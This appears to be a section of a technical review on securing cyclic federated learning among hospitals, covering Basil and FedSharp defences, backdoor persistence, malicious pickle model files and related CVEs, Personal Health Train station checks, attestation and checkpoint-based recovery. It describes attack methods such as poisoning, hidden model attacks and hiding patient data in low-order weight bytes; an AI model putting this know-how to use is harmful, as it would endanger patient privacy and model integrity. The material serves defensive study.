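Elkordy and colleagues tested the method on randomly split CIFAR-10 data with 100 simulated participants, 33 of them malicious, and ten copies of each model. The attackers replaced all the weights with random numbers, reversed the signs of the weights in randomly chosen layers, or used a "hidden" attack. In the hidden attack, they know all the honest models and send a model close to them that still harms training.

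Basil kept learning under all three attacks. It was up to 16 percentage points more accurate than UBAR, a defence for networks in which participants train in parallel and exchange models with their neighbours. Basil reached UBAR's best accuracy in about 100 rounds instead of 500, but this took about as much time because its participants train one after another.

The study also included an undefended ring, which amounts to cyclic training with one step per visit. It did very badly under attack but was more accurate than Basil when there were no attackers. A small batch gives only a rough estimate of the loss, so Basil sometimes picks an older model and loses the training that followed it. For the same reason, Basil learned more slowly when institutions had more models to choose from.

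This is direct evidence that sabotage can ruin a plain cycle, although the conditions were severe. A third of the participants were malicious, so the model visited only about two honest participants for each malicious one, and each honest visit lasted a single step. One attacker among ten hospitals would get far fewer chances. However, replacing all the weights with random numbers destroys everything the model has learned, so even one such attack per cycle would prevent lasting progress if it went unnoticed.

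Basil also comes with a convergence proof, for bowl-shaped losses and institutions with similar data. After T honest training steps, the expected loss of the averaged weights exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

L D² / (2T) + σ²/L

L is the upper limit on the curvature of the loss, D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and σ² measures the noise from using small batches. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second remains.

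The proof assumes that attackers' models have a higher loss than honest ones and that each honest step improves the model for the next institution. The derivation shows this improvement only for learning rates up to a certain limit, but the theorem requires rates at or above it, so the inequality appears to be reversed. The guarantee is weaker than it looks, although the experiments do not depend on this step.

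### When institutions have different data

Choosing the model with the lowest loss can also exclude honest institutions whose data are unusual. Suppose the two types of institution in the forgetting example, whose losses are lowest at −1 and +1, alternate around a ring. The weight starts at 0, and each institution trains for ten steps and then sends its model to the next two.

The first institution moves the weight to −0.65. The second institution's loss is 0.86 on that model and 0 on the starting model, so it trains from the starting model and moves the weight to +0.65. The third institution, which is of the same type as the first, chooses the model at −0.65 over the one at +0.65 and moves its weight to −0.88. Even without an attacker, the ring now has two models, one heading for −1 and the other for +1. Plain cyclic training would at least have kept a single model, with its weight alternating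 between −0.48 and +0.48.

In their hardest test, Elkordy and colleagues gave each participant images from only one class. Basil failed completely when attackers sent random weights or reversed signs, because a high loss could mean either a malicious model or an honest one trained on another class. UBAR failed as well.

The proposed remedy is for participants to share 5% of their data before training starts. They pass batches of examples around in groups, and each participant adds some of its own and shuffles the collection before sending it on. After the first pass, a recipient cannot tell who in the group contributed an example, if no participants collude. With this shared data, Basil withstood both attacks, and sharing only 0.5% still gave reasonable accuracy.

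Elkordy and colleagues intend this data sharing for data that are not sensitive, such as photographs of landmarks. Sharing patient records would defeat the purpose of cyclic training. Shuffling the scans hides which hospital each one came from, but it does not hide the patient. To share 5% of their scans lawfully, hospitals would also need the approvals that cyclic training was supposed to avoid. A public collection of similar scans might work instead, although Elkordy and colleagues did not test this.

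Data usually differ much less between hospitals than between single classes of photographs, so the loss would be more informative. The risk is greater for a specialist centre, because the institutions that train after it may keep choosing models that have not learned from its patients.

### FedSharp: comparing candidates and averaging them

A later method, *FedSharp*, restores some comparison and averaging of models to cyclic training. Each institution stores models from its 2b predecessors, so at least b of the models come from honest institutions. When its turn comes, it processes them in three stages.

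First, it takes the median of the stored values for each weight and measures how each model differs from these medians. It rejects a model if the difference is concentrated in a few weights. The measure is

R = √d × (largest difference) / (length of the whole difference)

Here d is the number of weights, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. R is 1 if a model differs equally in every weight and √d if it differs in only one. For a network with 90,000 weights, about the size used to recognize handwritten digits, √d is 300. Random noise gives an R of about 4.8, and the method rejects any model with an R above about 11.9. This screen is meant to catch a version of the hidden attack in which the attacker sends the average of the honest models with one weight changed by a large amount. Such a model can have a very low loss, so Basil may choose it.

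Next, the institution keeps the b remaining models with the lowest loss on its own data. Finally, it averages them and trains the result, with penalties that reduce the model's sensitivity to noise and limit how far local training can move the weights.

If the attackers' positions are unfavorable to the defender, half of the stored models can come from attackers. The paper notes that storing 2b + 1 models would guarantee an honest majority.

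The experiments used a ring of 100 participants with 33 attackers. On handwritten digits, FedSharp reached 93.5–94.9% accuracy across two attacks and two ways of dividing the data, compared with 29.4–38.1% for Basil. On CIFAR-10, it reached 32.8–48.8%, compared with 10.0–30.5%.

Much of this difference comes from simulated radio noise. The experiments added a small random error to every weight each time a participant sent a model, and these errors built up as models passed around the ring. When attackers sent random weights, Basil rejected all of their models but still lost most of its accuracy. It declined similarly with no attackers, and on CIFAR-10 it fell to the level of guessing. FedSharp averages 33 models, which cancels most of the noise from each transfer.

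Hospitals send model files over digital connections that correct transmission errors, so they would not have this noise. Without it, Basil's accuracy on the digits was higher than FedSharp's or within 1.3 percentage points of it, except under the hidden attack, where FedSharp was more accurate. The comparison also gave FedSharp five training steps per visit and Basil one. For hospitals, the most useful result is therefore the screen against hidden attacks, which kept the attackers' share of the averaged models to about 2%. The results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

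### What these methods do against backdoors

Neither study tested a backdoor, and there is little reason to expect Basil to stop one. Suppose an attacker trains the model properly on its own data and adds a backdoor that leaves the ordinary loss unchanged. The next institution receives a model that looks as good as any honest one and has had one more visit's training than the alternatives. The lowest-loss rule will usually pick that model, even when an honest one is available.

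FedSharp's screen checks for large changes in a few weights, so it may miss a backdoor created by ordinary training on poisoned data, which usually changes many weights a little. Averaging might help by diluting the backdoor. A single malicious model would supply a third of the average if the institution keeps three models (b = 3), but there is no dilution if it keeps only one (b = 1).

The models in a ring are also less independent than those a federated server compares. In a round of federated averaging, every institution starts from the same weights, so an honest update contains none of an attacker's changes from that round. In a ring, honest institutions after the attacker may already have continued training from its model. After a few stops, most of the stored models could carry the same backdoor, and comparing a new model with their median would not flag it.

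*Hammer and Anvil* argues that one kind of defence is rarely enough, because each kind used alone leaves a range of attacks that succeed. Comparing updates or combining them robustly works against attacks that move the weights far from the honest updates. Removing a backdoor afterwards by training on clean data works best when the attack has moved the weights only slightly. The study broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious participants out of 20, and sometimes with one.

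An honest institution in a cycle already does something similar to the second kind of defence when it trains the received model on clean data. Deliberate removal is more forceful. The study's method starts with a high learning rate and limits the size of the gradients so that training does not destroy the model. With 2,000 clean images, this removed a simple backdoor that one of 20 participants had planted through federated averaging.

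A hospital could try this before its normal training, but doing so might also erase what the model had learned from other hospitals. The theory assumes that the clean data resemble everyone's data, and few of the hospitals in the brain-imaging studies had close to 2,000 patients. In the study's experiments, combining removal with a comparison of updates withstood even attackers who knew all the honest updates and every detail of the defence. Comparing updates requires someone to collect them, which the server does in federated averaging.

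### The cost in transfers and privacy

Sending several copies removes the communication advantage of cyclic training. For ten institutions, the number of transfers per cycle or round is as follows:

| | One attacker expected | Three attackers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cyclic training | 10 | 10 |
| Federated averaging | 20 | 20 |
| Basil, b + 1 copies | 20 | 40 |
| FedSharp, 2b copies | 20 | 60 |

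If three attackers are expected and the network is the size of Denissen and colleagues', Basil would send 1.8 gigabytes per cycle and FedSharp 2.7, compared with 0.45 for a plain cycle. A federated server could apply Krum to all ten models with 20 transfers, or 0.9 gigabytes, and Krum's conditions allow for three attackers among ten.

Testing the stored models also takes computation. In Elkordy and colleagues' experiments, choosing a model took about three times as long as the training step that followed. The delay would matter less for hospitals that train for a whole epoch per visit, if they still tested the models on only a small batch.

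The extra copies also expose more private information. In a plain cycle of three or more institutions, an institution's two neighbours have to collude to isolate its update. With Basil, a successor usually holds both the model the institution started from and the model it produced, so the successor can subtract one from the other without colluding. When each model goes to four successors, three of them can do this. Basil trains for one step of plain gradient descent per visit, so the difference reveals the exact gradient.

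FedSharp makes this harder when b is more than 1, because a successor would have to work out which models the institution averaged before training. With b = 1, there is no averaging, so the exposure is the same as with Basil.

Federated averaging can avoid some of this conflict between checking and privacy. In Andreina and colleagues' method, validators examine only the averaged model, so secure aggregation can hide individual updates from the server while participants vote on the result. In a ring, institutions compare one another's models directly. Each would have to add its own differential-privacy noise before sending its model, which would also make the comparison less precise.

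## Securing the hand-over and recovering from an attack

An institution has to open a model's file before it can test the model, and with some file formats, opening the file can run a program that the sender put in it. In cyclic training, each hospital opens a file from another organisation every time it receives the model, often on a computer with access to its patients' records.

### Model files that run code

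Common software saves a trained network's weights with pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call almost any function on the recipient's computer. An attacker who edits the file can add a command that copies patient records or installs malicious software. The command runs when the recipient loads the model, before anyone can test the model's accuracy.

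Once such a program is running at one hospital in a chain, it can also add itself to the file that the hospital sends on, so it could spread to every member within one cycle. In federated averaging, a malicious file goes to the server first, and the attacker would have to take over the server to reach the other hospitals.

PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, has a weights-only mode that restricts what a pickle file can do. Researchers have found two serious flaws in this mode in recent years. In versions up to 2.5.1, an attacker could run commands on the recipient's computer even with the mode on, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws. The entry rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch's documentation had treated the mode as safe, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*. The second flaw allowed a specially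 made model file to corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code, according to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026). Version 2.10.0 fixed it.

Software for federated learning has had similar problems. According to *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), a malicious message could run code when the recipient decoded it in NVFlare versions before 2.7.2. A group that uses NVFlare for cyclic training should check that every member has updated to version 2.7.2 or later. Another federated system, vantage6, used pickle by default before version 4.0.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023).

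Weight-only formats, such as safetensors, store only the name, shape and values of each array of numbers, so the file contains no instructions to run. They suit cyclic training because the institutions agree on the architecture in advance, so each can build the network from its own copy of the code and load the numbers into it. Adam's running averages are also numbers and can be stored the same way. However, a bug in the program that reads the file could still be dangerous, and the weights can still contain a backdoor.

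### The Personal Health Train

Some systems are designed to send code between hospitals. In the Personal Health Train, a researcher packages an analysis with the software it needs. This package is the "train", and the institutions that hold data are the "stations". Each station runs the train on its data, adds the result and passes the train on. The train can also visit the stations repeatedly in a cycle, or run at all of them in parallel, with a central component to combine the results.

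Mou, Welten and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Learning for Melanoma Classification using Personal Health Train*, used the system to train a model to recognise eight kinds of skin lesion, including melanoma. They took 25,331 images from a public collection, set aside 5,066 for testing, and divided the rest evenly among three computers, two in Aachen and one in Mittweida. Each station had 6,755 images and used 80% for training and the rest for validation. The model, a ResNet-18 pretrained on everyday photographs, appears to have visited each station once, with 40 epochs of training per visit.

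| | Pooled training | Personal Health Train |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.40% | 71.83% |
| Recall, averaged over the eight diagnoses | 69.22% | 63.35% |

Recall is the share of images with a given diagnosis that the model recognises. About half the images show ordinary moles, so a model that always answered "mole" would be about 50% accurate. Average recall counts each diagnosis equally, so its larger drop suggests that the travelling model lost more recall on the rarer diagnoses.

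The training loss jumped each time the model reached a new station. Mou and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, but the stations had similar mixes of images, so the model may instead have partly memorised one station's images after 40 epochs and then done worse on the next station's unfamiliar ones. Shorter visits in a repeating cycle might have helped in either case, but the study did not test them.

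A second system, PHT-meDIC, is in use at German university hospitals. *Bringing the Algorithms to the Data* (de Arruda Botelho Herr, Graf and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of it on the same image collection, with three stations, a larger network and 20 epochs per station. The final accuracy was 0.681, against 0.682 for a model trained on the pooled data for 60 epochs. The apparent improvement over the earlier result is hard to judge because each station tested the model on its own images, whereas Mou and colleagues used one shared test set. Accuracy was 0.829 at the second station and 0.681 at the third, so the close match with pooled training may be partly luck.

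### What the stations check

PHT-meDIC protects a train as follows:

1. Each station reviews the proposed study and its code, and decides whether to take part.
2. When the train arrives, the station checks that it uses an approved base image, the underlying package of system software and libraries.
3. It verifies the researcher's signature on the code, the data query and the route.
4. It verifies a chain of signatures from earlier stations, which shows that the train has followed the planned route.
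5. It decrypts the earlier results and checks the previous station's signature on them. In a training run, these results include the model.
6. It runs the code with no network connection and with read-only access to the data, then signs and encrypts the new results.

These steps add little time. In the skin-lesion test, encryption and decryption took 5 minutes 31 seconds out of more than 37 hours.

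If a station changes the code inside the train, the next station will detect the change. But a dishonest station could run different code on its own computer, put the resulting weights into the unmodified train and sign them. The next station's checks would all pass. De Arruda Botelho Herr and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the system relies on stations to use real data.

Blocking network access makes it harder for malicious code to steal records, but the model still leaves the hospital. Changing the least significant of a weight's four bytes barely affects its value. In a network the size of Denissen and colleagues', malicious code could hide about 11 megabytes of patient data in those bytes without making the file larger.

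*Privacy-Preserving Linkage of Distributed Datasets using the Personal Health Train* (2023) notes that both PHT-meDIC and PADME, another implementation, place a major responsibility on station administrators, who have to inspect each train before running it. In *PASTA-4-PHT* (2026), Welten, Kindermann and colleagues automated part of this inspection. Their tool scans the code, libraries and base image for known weaknesses, then runs the train at simulated stations and records its network traffic. It found all six kinds of weakness they had planted, including an unsafe pickle file.

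Welten and colleagues then audited five trains from earlier studies. Three, including one that gathered statistics for the melanoma work, had 35 critical flaws each in their images. The train that trained the melanoma model had 22 low-severity and 8 medium-severity flaws, but no high or critical ones. The choice of base image therefore makes a large difference. They did not determine which flaws an attacker could exploit in practice, so the counts are a reason to update the software but do not measure the danger. A clean scan does not prove that a train is harmless, because malicious code could behave normally in the simulation and act only at a real hospital.

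### What signatures, hardware and identity checks can prove

Sheller and colleagues concluded in 2020 that institutions must analyse the privacy risks of training together, and should consider tamper-resistant hardware and proper identity management. They reasoned that every participant can tamper with its own part of the training. A privacy analysis might include trying membership inference on the model before releasing it. Tamper-resistant hardware and identity management, along with signatures, restrict who can take part and what they can do to the model.

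**Signatures and hashes** show who sent which weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An institution signs the hash with its private key to confirm that it sent those weights. The recipient can then reject a model that someone replaced in transit, and the group can later trace a bad model to its sender. In a cycle, the signature should also cover the visit number, or an attacker could resend an old model with a valid signature.

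A signature does not show how the sender produced the weights. A hospital that trained on poisoned data can still sign the resulting weights, and an intruder who has stolen a hospital's key can sign in its name.

**Protected hardware** can show which code ran. Intel's *Responsible Uses of Technology and Health Data During Times of Crisis* (2020) describes trusted execution environments, which hide a computation and its memory even from the operating system. Intel sells processors with this feature. In remote attestation, the processor signs a hash of the loaded code, so other institutions can check that the code matches the training program they agreed on. If the program also signs the weights it produces, the recipient can check that they came from that program. The recipient would then notice if a dishonest institution ran different code, edited the weights or left out the noise needed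 for differential privacy.

Attestation cannot show that the data were sound, because the hospital still supplies the images and labels. Zhong and colleagues' attack succeeded by poisoning very few of them. The guarantee also depends on the hardware having no flaws.

Protected hardware could also improve privacy. If the institutions decrypt the weights only inside it, an institution's neighbours cannot isolate its update by subtracting one model from another. However, each institution would then have to run its acceptance tests inside the protected hardware too.

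**Identity checks** prevent one attacker from posing as many institutions. Basil's choice between several models relies on this. A group of hospitals can verify each member and register its public key before training starts. The keys then show that two models came from different members, but those members may still be dishonest or working together.

The software that manages identities can also have security flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* describes one in NVFlare's dashboard that could let an attacker bypass its access controls without logging in and do things such as tamper with data or run code.

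### Going back to a clean model

Suppose ten institutions finish their fifth cycle and then discover that institution 3 has been tampering with the model. Every version since the tampering began is built on a model that institution 3 altered. To remove its influence completely, the other institutions can return to the last version from before the tampering and retrain without institution 3. The earlier the tampering began, the more training they have to repeat.

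| Tampering began in | Last clean model | Visits discarded | Honest visits to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 5 | institution 2's output in cycle 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Cycle 3 | institution 2's output in cycle 3 | 28 | 25 |
| Cycle 1 | institution 2's output in cycle 1 | 48 | 43 |

If nobody can tell when the attack began, the group has to assume it began in cycle 1 and restart from there. Each visit in the PHT-meDIC test ran 20 epochs and took about 12 hours. At that speed, repeating 7 visits would take about three and a half days, and repeating 43 would take about three weeks.

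Saved versions of the model (checkpoints) can help date the attack. If the group knows the backdoor's trigger, it can test the version from halfway through training, then keep halving the remaining range. This finds the first bad version among 50 in at most six tests, provided the backdoor persisted once it was planted. The signature on that version shows who sent it. A backdoor that built up gradually, or faded between visits, would be harder to date.

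The group also has to restore Adam's running averages from the same hand-over, because later averages include institution 3's gradients. If the institutions pass on estimates of how important each weight is, the group has to restore those too. If the attack ran code on the hospitals' computers, the hospitals should clean the computers and replace their signing keys before retraining, or the attacker could interfere with it.

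The saved models in Sheller and colleagues' "best local" method are not a reliable substitute for dated checkpoints, because an institution would replace its last clean copy with a tampered one that scored slightly better.

Sometimes the fault is an accident, such as swapped labels, and institution 3 can rejoin after correcting its data. If it wants to withdraw its data, the group has to return to the model from before institution 3's first visit, even if nobody tampered with anything.

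### Removing one contribution without retraining

A federated server can keep every institution's update from every round. If the tampering is discovered before the next round begins, the server can leave out institution 3's update and average the other nine, which removes the tampered update exactly. After later rounds, removal is only approximate, because the other institutions calculated their updates in those rounds from the affected model.

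In the one-weight example, one institution's shift of 10 moved the average by 1, and three rounds of honest training with r = 0.35 reduced this to 0.04. If the server then subtracts the original 1, the weight ends up 0.96 too low, because honest training had already corrected most of the shift. Three more rounds of honest training would reduce this error to 0.04. When honest data never trigger the change, r is 1 and the full shift remains, so subtraction removes it exactly. Subtraction therefore works best on the changes that last longest.

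A chain can use the same method if institution 2 has kept the model it sent to institution 3, and institution 4 has kept the model it received from institution 3. The difference between these two models is institution 3's update. But nothing has diluted the shift of 10, so subtracting it after three honest visits leaves the weight 9.6 too low. In a real network, the later institutions also trained a model that differed from the clean one by the full change instead of a tenth of it, so their updates are a poorer guide to the updates they would have made without the attack.

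Stored updates can also help identify an attacker. *FedBlock* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2024) mentions a detector that predicts each participant's next update from earlier ones and compares the prediction with that participant's actual update.

With secure aggregation, the server never sees individual updates, so it cannot use stored ones in these ways. To recover, it would have to return to an earlier averaged model and repeat the later rounds. This is still faster than recovery in a chain, because the institutions retrain in parallel. If the institutions are equally large, repeating five rounds takes as long as five visits, while a chain that goes back to cycle 1 has to repeat 43 visits one after another.

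Either kind of group could instead keep the current model and try to remove the backdoor by retraining it. The retraining in *Hammer and Anvil* removed a simple backdoor, but it used more clean images than most hospitals could supply. Continuing to train as usual is less reliable, because backdoors can survive hundreds of rounds of honest training.

### Keeping and protecting checkpoints

For a network the size of Denissen and colleagues', checkpoints from the 50 hand-overs in five cycles would take up only 6.75 gigabytes, including Adam's running averages. Protecting the checkpoints is harder than storing them. The difference between two consecutive checkpoints is one institution's update, so anyone who obtained the whole archive could isolate every update. Keeping all the checkpoints in one place would give an intruder a single target, possibly for years after training had ended.

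Saving one checkpoint per cycle exposes much less, because the difference between two checkpoints combines the training of all ten institutions. However, recovery requires a little more retraining. If institution 3 began tampering in cycle 5, the group would return to the end of cycle 4 and repeat nine honest visits instead of seven. The extra work is greatest when the compromised institution trains last, because the group must then also repeat the nine honest visits earlier in that cycle.

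Alternatively, each institution can keep an encrypted copy of every model it sends, while the group shares only the hashes. Nguyen and colleagues store a hash of each submitted model on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite. If the group needs institution 2's model from cycle 5, it can check the stored copy's hash against the recorded one before restarting. If institution 2 has lost its copy, the group can use the one institution 3 received, because the hash would reveal any change. A matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged, so the model could still have been compromised before it was hashed.

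The group must also decide when to delete old checkpoints. Deleting them early protects patients' privacy, but a backdoor may be discovered only after hospitals have started using the model. If no clean checkpoint is left by then, the group would have to retrain the model from the beginning or rely on approximate removal.
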